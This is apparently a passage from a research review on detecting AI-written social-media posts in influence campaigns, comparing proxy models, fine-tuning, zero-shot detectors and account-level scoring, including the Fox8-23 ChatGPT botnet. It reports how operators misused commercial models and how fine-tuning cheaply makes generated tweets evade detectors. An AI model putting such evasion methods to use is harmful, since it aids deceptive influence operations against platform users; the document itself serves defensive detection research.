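The target is the best-documented part of an influence campaign. Companies' reports usually name the platforms, languages, topics and intended audience, and these details can affect what kind of content a detector must handle. One Bangladeshi operator used Claude to write fake news for rural supporters of one party, many of whom read poorly, so the operator turned the text into audio and video for livestreams. A text detector on those platforms would have to transcribe the speech first.

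The size of individual campaigns is also fairly well documented. LKM Company's network had about 70 X accounts for its websites and more than 250 others that posted comments, while a Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics managed about a thousand accounts. Less is known about how attackers spread posts across accounts. In one case, OpenAI saw a Russian operator generate seven tweets from a single prompt and found six of them on six different X accounts, so a detector that scores whole accounts would have had few posts per account to average.

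Attackers' prompts to commercial models are well documented, and they differ from those that researchers tend to write. A Kenyan operator gave Claude talking points and hashtags and had it write exactly 50 spontaneous-looking tweets at a time. When the operator promoted a retail brand this way, every fifth post contained a link, whereas the imitation Reddit and Telegram messages seldom had one. Repeated paraphrase does occur with longer texts, though Dawkins and colleagues thought it an unlikely way to write a tweet. The Malaysian platform had a model rewrite real news articles several times before publishing them under invented names.

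Attackers can give a model much richer context than it had in the experiments. One group aligned with an Iranian opposition movement had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, copy his style and talk to his contacts. In contrast, Trokhymovych and colleagues based each persona on at most ten past conversations. Anthropic also found operators keeping instructions, including lists of banned words and approved sources, in files that the model reread in every session. Defenders who know that such files exist still have to guess what most of them contain.

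There is less evidence about editing. Several operators told the model to avoid the usual marks of AI writing, and companies can see that instruction but not what happens to the text afterwards. Investigators have found exact copies of generated text on X and Telegram, which shows that some attackers don't edit. But a search for exact copies can only find unedited text, so it can't show how common editing is. In the Iranian operation Antoniuk describes, the operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles, then placed them with news outlets under false names. Those articles may be partly human-written, and training a detector only on fully generated text would leave out such mixtures.

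Researchers know which base models attackers might use, but not how often attackers use each one. Nobody can say what share of influence posts comes from Claude, ChatGPT or a private copy of Qwen, because each company counts only its own users and no one counts the private copies. Knowing the company also doesn't identify the exact model. The misuse that Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and not the more powerful Fable and Mythos, except in one case where the user was trying to copy the model's abilities. A defender who always imitates attackers with the newest and strongest model may therefore be using the wrong one.

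Attackers' use of fine-tuning is the hardest part to find out about. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* shows that criminals use retrained models, but most of those were trained to stop refusing requests, not to write like the users of one platform. None of the influence campaigns described here is known to have trained a model to imitate a platform's users. That is only weak evidence that attackers don't do it, because tuning is quick and cheap, and an attacker who tunes an open-weight model on a private machine leaves no record with any AI company.

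## How close must the proxy model be to the attacker's model?

Researchers can measure how much a wrong guess about the attacker's model or its fine-tuning weakens a detector. They run several generators themselves, train the detector on the output of one and test it on the output of another. Dawkins and colleagues did this with twelve tweet generators.

### Twelve generators

Dawkins and colleagues started with 11,000 human tweets, 1,000 on each of 11 controversial topics such as abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine. All were posted before March 2022, when few tweets can have been AI-written. The 505,159 AI tweets came from GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters. They used each model as released and in two fine-tuned versions, one tuned on 800 general tweets from 2019 and the other on 2,000.

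For the main comparison, GPT-4o summarised the topic and stance of each human tweet, and each of the twelve generators wrote a new tweet from that summary. The best detector was RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, which the researchers trained to tell AI tweets from human ones.

They also removed two artefacts. Earlier researchers had found the human tweets on feminism by searching for particular hashtags, so every tweet contained at least one. Dawkins and colleagues kept a pair of tweets only if the AI tweet did too. They also deleted links and mentions of other users, because the tuned models produced unrealistic ones and an attacker could easily add real ones afterwards. Leaving these in would have made the tuned GPT-4o look easier to detect, with a detection accuracy of 79.2% instead of 71.6%.

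The 71.6% is the matched-data accuracy for GPT-4o tuned on 2,000 tweets, compared with 99.9% for the untuned GPT-4o and 50% for guessing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector catches every tweet from the untuned model but only 13% of those from the tuned one. If 1 tweet in 1,000 came from the tuned model, only about 1 in 80 flagged tweets would be AI-written. Changing the prompt had a smaller effect than tuning. Matched-data accuracy was 86.7% when the untuned GPT-4o wrote variations on a human tweet.

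People were worse than the detector at spotting AI-written tweets. Dawkins and colleagues paid 250 online workers to label 30 tweets each as human or AI-written, and excluded 94 who missed obvious giveaways, such as a tweet that began "As an AI assistant". The rest were right 61.2% of the time when the AI tweets came from the untuned GPT-4o and 53.9% when they came from the tuned one. Participants looked for formal language, correct grammar, too many emojis and generic content. These cues helped them with the untuned model's tweets but misled them with the tuned model's. A platform that sends doubtful posts to human reviewers therefore shouldn't expect them to correct the detector's mistakes.

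### From the exact model to a rough guess

The next table shows what happens as the detector's training tweets come from models less and less similar to the target. The two targets are the 1-billion-parameter Llama tuned on 800 tweets and GPT-4o tuned on 2,000. A sister model has the same base as its target but was tuned on the other number of tweets (2,000 for Llama, 800 for GPT-4o).

| Source of the AI training tweets | Accuracy on tuned Llama-1B | Accuracy on tuned GPT-4o |
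|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 86.4% | 71.9% |
| Its sister model | 78.2% | 69.4% |
| Best tuned model from the other company | 77.8% | 67.0% |
| The same model without tuning | 56.1% | 50.5% |

Matching the fine-tuning mattered far more than matching the model. Against the tuned Llama, a defender who used a tuned GPT-4o-mini would do almost as well as one who used the sister model. A defender who correctly guessed the 1-billion-parameter Llama but didn't tune it would do only slightly better than chance. No detector trained on an untuned model's tweets scored above 56.1% on any of the eight tuned targets.

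The amount of tuning seems to matter too. For six of the eight targets, the best proxy was a model with a different base, tuned on the same number of tweets as the target, rather than the sister. Many of the differences are small, and each figure comes from a single run. Dawkins and colleagues report two matched-data figures for GPT-4o tuned on 800 tweets, 72.3% and 75.1%, so a gap of two or three points between proxies may be noise.

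If the attacker doesn't tune their model, a detector can work well even when the proxy differs from that model in almost every other way. A detector trained on tweets from the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama was 97.8% accurate on the untuned GPT-4o. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports a similar result for longer text, where a RoBERTa detector trained on ChatGPT's answers had an AUC of at least 0.976 on answers from each of five open-weight models.

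Detectors can transfer better in one direction than the other, though. A detector trained on the untuned GPT-4o-mini was only 71.3% accurate on the untuned 1-billion-parameter Llama, while one trained on that Llama was 94.6% accurate on GPT-4o-mini. Pu, Zhang and colleagues had already found in *On the Zero-Shot Generalization of Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) that detectors trained on a medium-sized model's text generalised to larger versions of that model, but that no detector generalised to every generator.

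### How much of the loss comes from the proxy

For GPT-4o tuned on 2,000 tweets, a detector trained on the model's own output falls 28 points short of perfect accuracy. Using the sister model as a proxy lowers accuracy by another 2.5 points, and using the best tuned Llama lowers it by 5. With either proxy, most of the shortfall would therefore remain even if the defender had the attacker's model. Using the untuned GPT-4o adds 21 points to the 28-point shortfall, so poor imitation accounts for a much larger share of it.

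Dawkins and colleagues conclude that closely related tuned models are not a viable substitute for the attacker's own. This is fair for the finished detector, since 69% accuracy on single tweets is too low for most purposes. But when the target is GPT-4o, the proxy isn't the main reason for the low accuracy, because using the real model's output would raise it only to 72%. Their conclusion fits the tuned Llama better. For that target, the detector loses 14 points even with matched data, and another 8 when the data comes from the sister model.

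The defender also can't know which proxy is best until after the test. A defender who picked one of the seven other tuned models at random would lose about 7 points of accuracy on average when the target is GPT-4o tuned on 2,000 tweets, and about 9 points across all eight targets. The loss might be larger at a false-positive rate of 1%, but the paper reports the proxies' results only as accuracy.

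A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy on individual posts matters less when a detector judges whole accounts. Suppose it judges 25 posts from an account separately and goes with the majority, its errors are independent, and it is equally accurate on human and AI posts. With 71.9% accuracy on individual posts, it classifies about 99% of accounts correctly, and with 69.4% it classifies about 98% correctly. With 50.5%, the accuracy when untuned GPT-4o is the proxy, the figure is only 52%. The first two figures are too optimistic because real errors aren't independent: someone who writes like the model will do so in post after post. The tuned proxy would still be useful here, unlike the untuned one.

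It is also unclear how much of the 28 points comes from real similarity between the tweets. An accuracy of 71.9% means the total variation distance between the tuned model's tweets and the human ones is at least 0.44. The distance could be larger, and a stronger detector might pick up differences that RoBERTa missed. More training tweets of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, since halving their number made no significant difference where the researchers tried it.

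#### A test that favours the proxies

All the tuned models were trained on the same collection of 2019 tweets, by similar procedures, and generated text from the same prompts. The human tweets used to train the detectors also came from the same sources as those used to test them. A real defender would have to guess what data the attacker used for tuning, and might easily choose tweets from the wrong country or political group.

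Hashtag use is one example of how the shared data could help a detector. On the 0 to 1 scale used earlier for emojis, tuned versions of all four models scored 0.22 to 0.29 lower than human tweets for hashtags. This is probably because general tweets contain fewer hashtags than tweets found by searching for hashtags. A detector could learn this difference from any of the tuned models and apply it to the others. Removing pairs with unequal search hashtags would have reduced the difference, but perhaps not eliminated it. If an attacker tuned a model on activists' tweets, that model might not have this weakness.

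### Why fine-tuning changes so much

Before releasing their models, companies train them to follow instructions and give helpful answers, which seems to leave a recognisable style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) suggests that detectors may rely partly on that style. If models from different companies share some of it, a detector trained on one untuned model will often work on another, but it will fail once tuning replaces that style with the style of ordinary tweets. The tuned models swore about as often as the human users, although the tweets used for tuning had passed OpenAI's content filter.

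Tuning can also reverse a clue that a text is AI-written. The untuned GPT-4o used more hashtags than the human users, but the tuned version used fewer, so a rule that treats many hashtags as a sign of AI would flag the human users more often than the tuned model. *When Personalization Tricks Detectors* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found such reversals when models imitated particular writers' styles.

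*Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) explains in more detail what carries over from one generator to another, by splitting a trained detector's score into two components. One is how predictable a text is, which the underlying language model could already measure before detector training. The other is what the detector learned from its training data. On text from generators that were not in the training data, predictability alone gave an AUC between 0.72 and 0.86, and the learned component only 0.55 to 0.60.

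The tweets fit this explanation fairly well. Scoring tweets by how predictable they are to GPT-2 separates the untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama's tweets from human ones with an AUC of 0.86, but the AUC is only 0.63 and 0.56 for the two tuned versions. Tuning removes most of the general signal, so a detector has to rely on traits of the particular model. Some of those traits evidently carry over between models tuned on the same tweets, since the sister models were useful as proxies.

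Detectors that rely on predictability mistake some human writing for AI text, because careful formal prose is predictable too. When one of Smirnov's detectors was set to catch 90% of the text from new generators, it also flagged 69% of the formal human writing in a collection it had not been trained on.

Tuning also makes longer text harder to detect. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) had models write literary passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The commercial detector Pangram flagged 97% of the passages from models given only instructions and examples, but 3% of those from versions of ChatGPT tuned on an author's complete works, at a median cost of $81 per author. Pangram had no training data from these tuned models, so the drop reflects both the detector's unfamiliarity with their output and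 the greater difficulty of detecting tuned text. A detector trained on their output might have done much better.

### Detectors that use another model's probabilities

Zero-shot detectors seem to avoid the need for a proxy because they require no training on AI-written examples. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability, and AI text tends to contain more probable tokens than human text. The detector runs a suspicious text through a language model, called the measurement model, and turns the probabilities into a score.

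The simplest score is the average logarithm of the words' probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT, a more refined method, asks whether the text is more probable than similar texts would be:

score = (log-probability of the text − *μ*) / *σ*.

Here *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probability across alternative texts, which the method creates by choosing other words in the same contexts. Suppose their mean is −120 and their standard deviation is 10. A text with a log-probability of −100 then scores 2, which suggests that AI wrote it, while one with −125 scores −0.5.

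These probabilities are most informative when they come from the model that wrote the text. A defender who doesn't have that model must use another, so the measurement model is also a proxy. It isn't used to generate imitation attacks, but a poor choice still makes the detector worse.

Dawkins and colleagues tested this with Fast-DetectGPT. On tweets from the 1-billion-parameter Llama tuned on 800 tweets, its AUC was 0.815 when that same model was the measurement model. The AUC fell to 0.720 with the untuned Llama and to 0.690 with the sister model. They were surprised that this closely related tuned model did no better than the untuned one, and concluded that such detectors aren't robust to even minor changes in the measurement model.

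Whether the sister model does worse than the untuned model depends on the method. With Fast-DetectGPT, the untuned model beat the sister for three of the four tuned Llamas, but with the simple log-probability score, the sister was slightly better for all four, by about 0.02. With both methods, the exact model did clearly better than either substitute, and the two substitutes were about equally good.

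When a defender trains a detector on a proxy's output, by contrast, the sister model is a much better proxy than the untuned one (78.2% against 56.1% for this target). A plausible reason is that tuning changes what a model usually writes more than it changes the probabilities it assigns to text it didn't write. The untuned Llama would seldom write a rude tweet full of typos, but it can still assign useful probabilities to one.

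Fast-DetectGPT wasn't accurate enough for practical use even when its measurement model was the exact model that had written the tweets. In that case, it caught between 3% and 7% of the tuned Llamas' tweets at a false-positive rate of 1%. For the tuned versions of GPT-4o, whose word probabilities the researchers couldn't use, no measurement model they tried gave an AUC above 0.56.

A proxy model doesn't have to be as large as the attacker's. *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2023) reports that small models were generally better than large ones at detecting other models' text. Choosing a proxy from the same family as the attacker's model could still help. For text from OPT-6.7B, one of Meta's older models, the best substitutes were other OPT models.

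### Bringing the measurement model closer

A defender can adjust the measurement model they already have instead of looking for a better one. An earlier method, DALD, fine-tunes this model on text from a stronger model such as GPT-4. Another, Glimpse, reconstructs a commercial model's probabilities from the few its API returns, but OpenAI's API no longer returns these probabilities for GPT-4.

Wong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *kNNProxy*, avoid both fine-tuning and repeated API calls. Their method has four steps:

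1. Collect text from the attacker's suspected model, or from one that writes similarly.
2. Store every context in that text together with the word that followed it.
3. For each word of a suspicious text, find the most similar stored contexts and calculate how often each possible word came next, giving closer matches more weight.
4. Blend these frequencies with the measurement model's own probabilities, and give the result to an ordinary zero-shot detector.

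The blend for each word is

adjusted probability = *λ* × measurement model's probability + (1 − *λ*) × stored-text probability,

where *λ* lies between 0 and 1, and is smaller when the stored contexts match well.

Wong and colleagues tested the method on text from eight commercial models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, using GPT-4's answers as the stored text. The average AUC rose from 0.893 to 0.954 for Fast-DetectGPT and from 0.974 to 0.990 for Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that compares the probabilities of two models.

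Stored text from the company that made the target model didn't always work best. For detecting Claude 3 Sonnet, text from GPT-4 gave an AUC of 0.966 and text from a Claude model gave 0.916, perhaps because the GPT-4 collection was more varied or its style was closer to that of newer models. The choice of measurement model still made a large difference after the adjustment. The average AUC was 0.836 with Falcon-7B and 0.953 with the version trained to follow instructions. The commercial models had also been trained to follow instructions, so this is another case where matching the later training mattered.

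A harder test included paraphrased and deliberately altered text, and used stored text from a different model than the one to be detected. The method raised Binoculars' average F1 score from 0.74 to 0.91, so it can help even when the defender has guessed the wrong model. But all of these were standard models that anyone could use, and ordinary trained detectors also transfer best to such models. To adjust for a privately tuned model, the defender would need text from that model or from a good imitation of it.

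A small sample of real text might be enough to start with. *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?* (Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares a text's style with the average style of known AI examples. The researchers adapted it to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 by recalculating that average from as few as 25 new examples, which substantially improved detection. However, those examples came from known models. The detector also caught only 4% of AI text in a collection with many informal posts, so it may not work on tweets.

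### A detector for private fine-tuned models

In *PhantomHunter*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025) report much better results on tuned models that were not used to train their detector. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral on text from several subjects, then compared the probabilities that the tuned and untuned models gave to the same texts. Although tuning changed the models' writing, the probabilities were still more alike within a family (a base model and its tuned versions) than between families.

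PhantomHunter uses the resemblance as follows:

1. It runs a text through the three untuned base models and records the probability that each gives to every word.
2. A neural network turns the three lists of probabilities into a set of features. During training, it learns to give similar features to texts from the same family and different ones to texts from other families.
3. A classifier uses these features to estimate which family the text came from.
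4. Three further classifiers, one for each family, judge whether the text is AI-written, and the detector weights their answers by the family estimate.

Shi and colleagues trained the detector, PhantomHunter, on scientific abstracts from the base models and from versions tuned on physics and several other subjects, then tested it on abstracts from versions tuned on computer science. In another experiment, they trained it on answers from models tuned on medicine and general questions, and tested it on answers from models tuned on finance. The F1 score, averaged over the human and AI classes, was between 96% and 97% in every test. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PhantomHunter caught 99.45% of the AI texts, while the best of four commercial services caught 69.9%.

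The base models' probabilities were the most important part of the design. When Shi and colleagues replaced them with features from RoBERTa, which uses only the text, the F1 score fell to between 81% and 90%. The family estimate was much less reliable than the final answer. Its F1 score was as low as 48%, so PhantomHunter can detect that a text is AI-written without correctly identifying the family it came from.

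The test set contained only about 820 human texts, so a 1% false-positive rate is about eight texts, and the 99.45% figure is less certain than it looks. The human texts also came from the same collections as those used in training, whereas a platform would receive far more varied human writing.

#### Do the two results conflict?

Dawkins and colleagues found that related tuned models were poor substitutes for the attacker's own model, but Shi and colleagues trained on related tuned models and succeeded. The results are compatible because the experiments used different text and different detectors.

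The texts in the PhantomHunter test were longer than the tweets. Nearly 98% had at least 300 characters, while the human tweets averaged about 140. An ordinary RoBERTa detector had F1 scores between 80% and 89% on the unseen tuned models in the PhantomHunter test. In the tweet experiment, RoBERTa detectors trained on a sister model were between 67% and 78% accurate. F1 and accuracy are different measures, but the abstracts and answers in the PhantomHunter test were probably easier to detect than the tweets with any method.

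The rest of PhantomHunter's advantage comes from combining training with model probabilities, which Dawkins and colleagues tested separately. Their trained detector used only the text, and their zero-shot detectors put a measurement model's probabilities into a fixed formula. PhantomHunter learns from examples how to use the probabilities of several base models. Dawkins and colleagues found that an untuned Llama is about as good a measurement model as a related tuned model, which suggests that PhantomHunter's approach might work on tweets too, at least to some extent. Their tweets are available to other researchers, who could test this kind of detector on the half that came from Llama models.

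PhantomHunter would be harder to apply to the other half, because it needs to run the base model and OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o for others to run. It would have to rely on probabilities from other families' models, which were of little use to the zero-shot detectors in the tweet experiment. Even for open-weight models, the defender must include the right family among the detector's base models. Shi and colleagues did not test their detector on Qwen or DeepSeek, the two families that Chinese police teams had reportedly tried for influence work.

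## How much does imitating the attacker's behaviour help?

Dawkins and colleagues varied the attacker's model and its fine-tuning, but they did not set up any generator to write like a particular person. Trokhymovych and colleagues used only two models, fine-tuned neither, and focused on the prompts and context. They assumed that an attacker would want each bot to pass for a real member of a discussion, so they had the models reply in place of Reddit and Telegram users. The models were always given a persona, and in one mode also the user's five most similar past threads.

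The researchers chose up to 200 active users from each of 20 Reddit forums and 16 Telegram chats. Two models, Gemma 3n and Qwen3, replied in the most recent half of each user's threads (at most 20 threads), and the researchers drew the personas and the similar threads from the older threads. Each model wrote every reply once in each mode, so a real message has up to four imitations, giving 263,594 pairs from 73,521 real messages. Both messages in a pair answer the same thread, so a detector can't tell them apart by topic. No user appears in both the training data and the test data.

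Three small language models fine-tuned as detectors had AUCs between 0.96 and 0.97 on the test messages. The five similar threads made the imitations somewhat harder to detect. The best detector's AUC was 0.953 on replies written with the threads and 0.986 on replies written without them.

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues measured the effect of each part of an imitation separately, using replies that nine models wrote to imitate users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. Adding a persona hardly changed how accurately a detector identified the replies. Adding ten of the user's own replies lowered its accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding related earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. A defender who adds only a persona therefore leaves out most of what makes such imitations hard to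 detect.

Pagan and colleagues retrained the detector for each kind of reply, so each accuracy they report is for a detector trained and tested on the same kind. These results show how much an attacker gains by imitating users. Whether training on such imitations also helps a defender depends on how well the detector does on real attacks.

### A botnet that exposed itself

Trokhymovych and colleagues tested their detectors on Fox8-23, a collection of Twitter accounts from *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023). Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests, and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it between October 2022 and April 2023. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Some of the others kept linking to the same three dubious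 news sites, including fox8.news.

The bot half of the collection consists of all 1,140 accounts in the search results that linked to any of these sites. They followed one another, posted stolen selfies and mainly promoted cryptocurrency. Some of their accidental refusals mentioned OpenAI, so the operator probably used ChatGPT. The human half consists of 1,140 accounts from older research collections, with tweets from years before ChatGPT.

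Trokhymovych and colleagues also tested detectors trained on other researchers' data. One used *MultiSocial*, a dataset by Macko, Kopal and colleagues (2024), in which seven models paraphrased social media posts three times over. Another was OSM-Det, which Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built for *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* Its training data, AIGTBench, combines public datasets with model-polished posts, model answers to questions, and articles that models wrote from a title and summary. Trokhymovych and colleagues also tested GECScore, which needs no training. It has a language model correct a text's grammar, and treats text that needs few corrections as more likely to be AI-written.

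The table gives each detector's AUC on Fox8-23, first for single posts and then for whole accounts. An account's score is the average of its posts' scores.

| Detector | Training data | Single posts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | Imitated users | 0.720 | 0.989 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | Imitated users | 0.714 | 0.972 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Imitated users | 0.722 | 0.941 |
| Linguistic statistics | Imitated users | 0.602 | 0.907 |
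| OSM-Det | AIGTBench | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| GECScore | None | 0.593 | 0.811 |
| XLM-RoBERTa | MultiSocial | 0.582 | 0.744 |

The three language models trained on imitated users did best on both measures, although their training data contained no tweets and probably no text from the model the bots used. mBERT's 0.989 slightly overstates what a defender without Fox8-23 would achieve, because they would have had no reason to choose mBERT. XLM-RoBERTa did best on the imitation messages, so its 0.972 is a fairer estimate.

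### From posts to accounts

Averaging helps because a detector's mistakes on single posts partly cancel out. If the scores are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for bots and people, then

AUC for *n* posts = Φ(√*n* × Φ⁻¹(AUC for one post)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. For an AUC of 0.72, Φ⁻¹ is about 0.58. With 20 posts, this becomes 0.58 × 4.47 = 2.6, and the AUC rises to 0.995.

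The actual figure for mBERT is about 0.97 with 20 posts per account and 0.989 with all posts. If the posts' scores were independent, the figure with all posts would be practically 1. Fox8-23 has on average about 131 tweets per bot and 191 per person, according to the counts in Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), *TRACE-Bot*.

The gap probably arises because errors on posts from one account aren't independent, and averaging doesn't remove an error that keeps recurring. If any two posts from an account have a correlation of *ρ* in their scores, then *n* posts are worth only

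*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. A correlation of just 0.05 makes 20 posts worth about 10, which gives an AUC of 0.97, as observed. At that correlation, no number of posts is ever worth more than 20 independent ones.

Errors also seem to be more persistent in some detectors than in others. The three language models have almost the same AUC on single posts, but their AUCs on accounts range from 0.941 to 0.989. A defender who wants to judge accounts should therefore compare detectors on accounts rather than on single posts.

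The single-post results may also be too pessimistic. Yang and Menczer couldn't guarantee that ChatGPT wrote everything the bots posted, and 38% of the bots' tweets were retweets or quotes of other tweets. The test counts any human-written text among the bots' posts as AI text. If the detector couldn't distinguish a third of the posts labelled as AI from human posts, an AUC of 0.83 on the other two-thirds would fall to 0.72 overall. Such posts have less effect when scores are averaged across an account, as long as the model wrote most of the account's other posts.

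#### What else separates the accounts

Averaging strengthens any consistent difference between the bots and the people, including differences that have nothing to do with AI. Fox8-23 has several of these. *POLAR* (Bento, Buzelin and colleagues, 2026) scored each account by whether its language was closer to words about scams and finance or to words about daily life. This score alone separated the bots from the people with an AUC of 0.961. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on part of Fox8-23 that was 98.5% accurate without using any tweets, only profile information such as an account's description, creation date and number of followers.

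The detectors trained on imitated users had no access to profiles, and they can't have learned from their training pairs that talk of cryptocurrency is a sign of AI. But they may give slightly higher scores to promotional or news-like prose than to everyday chat, because models tend to write that way. This would hardly matter for a single tweet, but over 130 tweets from an account that does little except promote cryptocurrency, it could add a lot to the account's score. Comparing the bots with people who tweeted about cryptocurrency in 2023 would show how large this effect is.

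A good result on Fox8-23 can be misleading. Yang and Menczer averaged the scores from OpenAI's detector of AI text over each account's tweets, and the best threshold gave an F1 score of 0.84 on Fox8-23. When they applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it flagged 815 of them, or 41%. They checked by hand the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Many of the others had only one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores to tweets like "thank you" and "amen".

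The problem was already present in Fox8-23. The bots' average scores had a mean of 57.7 and a standard deviation of 2.6, while the people's had a mean of 48.6 and a standard deviation of 9.7. If both sets of scores were roughly normally distributed, the threshold of 52.7 caught 97% of the bots but also flagged about a third of the people, and a threshold that flagged only 1% of the people would have caught practically no bots. The detectors trained on imitated users separate the two groups much better, but Trokhymovych and colleagues don't report a test on random accounts.

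### Did realism cause the improvement?

Trokhymovych and colleagues conclude that training a detector on rephrased posts isn't enough, and that realistic, context-aware imitations are valuable. The best evidence is the comparison between the two XLM-RoBERTa detectors, which share a base model but were trained on different data. Their AUCs on accounts are 0.972 and 0.744. If account scores were normally distributed, with equal spread for bots and genuine accounts, the first detector would catch about 65% of the bots at a false-positive rate of 1%, and the second about 8%. OSM-Det would catch about 21%.

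The training data therefore seems to matter a great deal. But the datasets differ in much more than realism.

| | Imitated users | MultiSocial | AIGTBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models produced the text | Replied in a user's place | Paraphrased posts | Polished posts, answered questions, wrote articles |
| Size | 263,594 pairs | 472,097 texts | About 42 million texts |
| Generators | 2 | 7 | 12 |
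| Languages | 17 | 22 | English only |
| Social media platforms | Reddit, Telegram | Telegram, Twitter, Gab, Discord, WhatsApp | Medium, Quora, Reddit |

Some of these differences can't explain the improvement, because they favour the other datasets. Both are larger and have more generators, and MultiSocial includes tweets. The choice of platform can matter. Macko and colleagues found that detectors trained on Telegram posts had an average AUC of 0.95 on tweets, compared with 0.82 for those trained on Discord posts. But Telegram is MultiSocial's largest source, so the choice of platform can't be why that dataset did worse. OSM-Det may have done worse partly because posts on Medium, Quora and Reddit are usually much longer than tweets.

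A more likely explanation is that the imitated users' messages were new text. A model replying to a thread has to generate the content itself, instead of keeping most of what a person wrote, as it does when paraphrasing a post. The fox8 bots also posted new tweets and replies, but a plain instruction to reply to the thread, without a persona or past messages, would have matched them in producing new text.

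The imitation was probably more elaborate than the attack. There is no sign that the fox8 operator gave ChatGPT a real user's history to copy. About 12% of the accidental refusals came from requests that ChatGPT couldn't carry out, such as looking up a particular tweet to reply to it. The detectors did well on these bots even though the bots don't seem to have behaved as the imitation assumed.

The choice of generator may also have contributed. The MultiSocial detector had an AUC of 0.812 on the imitated users' messages written by Gemma and 0.596 on those written by Qwen, although both models had the same instructions, personas and threads. Adding the five similar threads to make the prompt more realistic had a smaller effect, lowering the detector's AUC from 0.747 to 0.656. Some of the improvement on Fox8-23 could come from Gemma 3n and Qwen3 writing more like ChatGPT than the models in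 MultiSocial do.

Detectors trained on paraphrases don't fail everywhere, either. The MultiSocial detector had an AUC of 0.935 on AIGTBench, which contains text from quite different tasks. Trokhymovych and colleagues don't report how their own detectors do on MultiSocial and AIGTBench, so we can't tell whether detectors trained on realistic imitations work better in general or only on Fox8-23.

Without imitating attackers' behaviour, OSM-Det still reached 0.861 and GECScore 0.811 on accounts, although both did poorly on single posts. Realistic data isn't sufficient by itself. The detector based on linguistic statistics was trained on the same imitated users as the language models, but it did slightly worse than OSM-Det on single posts.

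A direct test would keep the threads, generators and detector the same and change only the prompt. One detector would learn from replies written from a bare instruction, another from replies written with a persona, and a third from replies written with a persona and similar threads. Trokhymovych and colleagues already have the second and third kinds of text, but trained each detector on both together. If all three detectors did equally well on Fox8-23, a defender could skip the personas and the search for similar threads.

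### One old botnet

Trokhymovych and colleagues point out that Fox8-23 dates from before AI text reached its present quality, and that its bots were relatively easy to spot because they had revealed themselves. They expect that detectors that do well on it may struggle against more advanced bots. Their data supports this, since all their detectors were worse at detecting the larger model's messages than the smaller one's. Yang and Menczer's method of finding the bots was also more likely to catch careless operators, and much of the other evidence on AI misuse has the same bias.

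The 1,140 accounts in Fox8-23 also seem to belong to a single botnet, so the collection is less varied than its size might suggest. The margin of error for mBERT's account AUC is only 0.002, but it describes how much the result would change with a different sample of the same accounts. It doesn't include the variation between attackers, which could be far larger and can't be estimated from one botnet.

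### Bots that use fine-tuned models

Trokhymovych and colleagues left out fine-tuned models because they thought the resources required made attackers less likely to use them on a large scale. This is doubtful, because the fine-tuning in Dawkins and colleagues' experiment cost at most $26. The fine-tuning also made single posts much harder to detect.

Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, compared prompting a model to imitate a user with tuning it to do so. They gave Qwen3 three of a user's past exchanges on X and had it answer a fourth post in the same style. They then tuned the model on 5,000 such examples, which took about 100 minutes on one graphics card. A classifier sorted the replies into human, prompted and tuned. With the best combination of features, its F1 score in English was 0.80 on prompted replies and 0.64 on tuned ones, and in German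 it was 0.83 and 0.69. The tuned model's replies were therefore harder to detect than the prompted model's, although both models were given the same examples of the user's writing.

Pagan and colleagues had more mixed results when they added tuning to prompts that already contained examples and related posts. Tuning made some models' replies easier to detect, especially those of models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions. Models with that training benefited more, plausibly because tuning mainly removes the polished style of an AI assistant, which the other models never had. If so, attackers who start from an ordinary chat model, as the fox8 operator probably did, would have the most to gain from tuning.

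The good results on accounts are compatible with the poor results on tuned posts because the experiments tested largely different things. Dawkins and colleagues tested single posts that they had generated with tuned models, while Trokhymovych and colleagues tested real accounts that probably all ran untuned models. Neither experiment shows how well a detector could recognise an account whose posts all come from a tuned model.

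Averaging would help only if the detector still had some signal on single posts. If its AUC on tuned posts were 0.55, then with 130 posts per account and a correlation of 0.05, its AUC on accounts would rise to only about 0.70. Trokhymovych and colleagues suggest tuning a model on each user's own messages as a next step. Messages from such models would make better training data against this kind of attacker, and testing the detector on a held-out set of them would show whether averaging still works.

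## Do many varied proxies work better than one close copy?

A defender who doesn't know which model, prompts or fine-tuning an attacker uses can make one careful guess or spread the effort over many rougher ones. The careful guess works better if it is right, but a wrong one can leave the defender with a poor detector. In the tweet experiment by Dawkins and colleagues, a detector trained on an untuned proxy performed close to chance against tuned models. Training on many proxies makes the result depend less on any single guess. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from images, because researchers can download thousands of image generators.

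### Thousands of image generators

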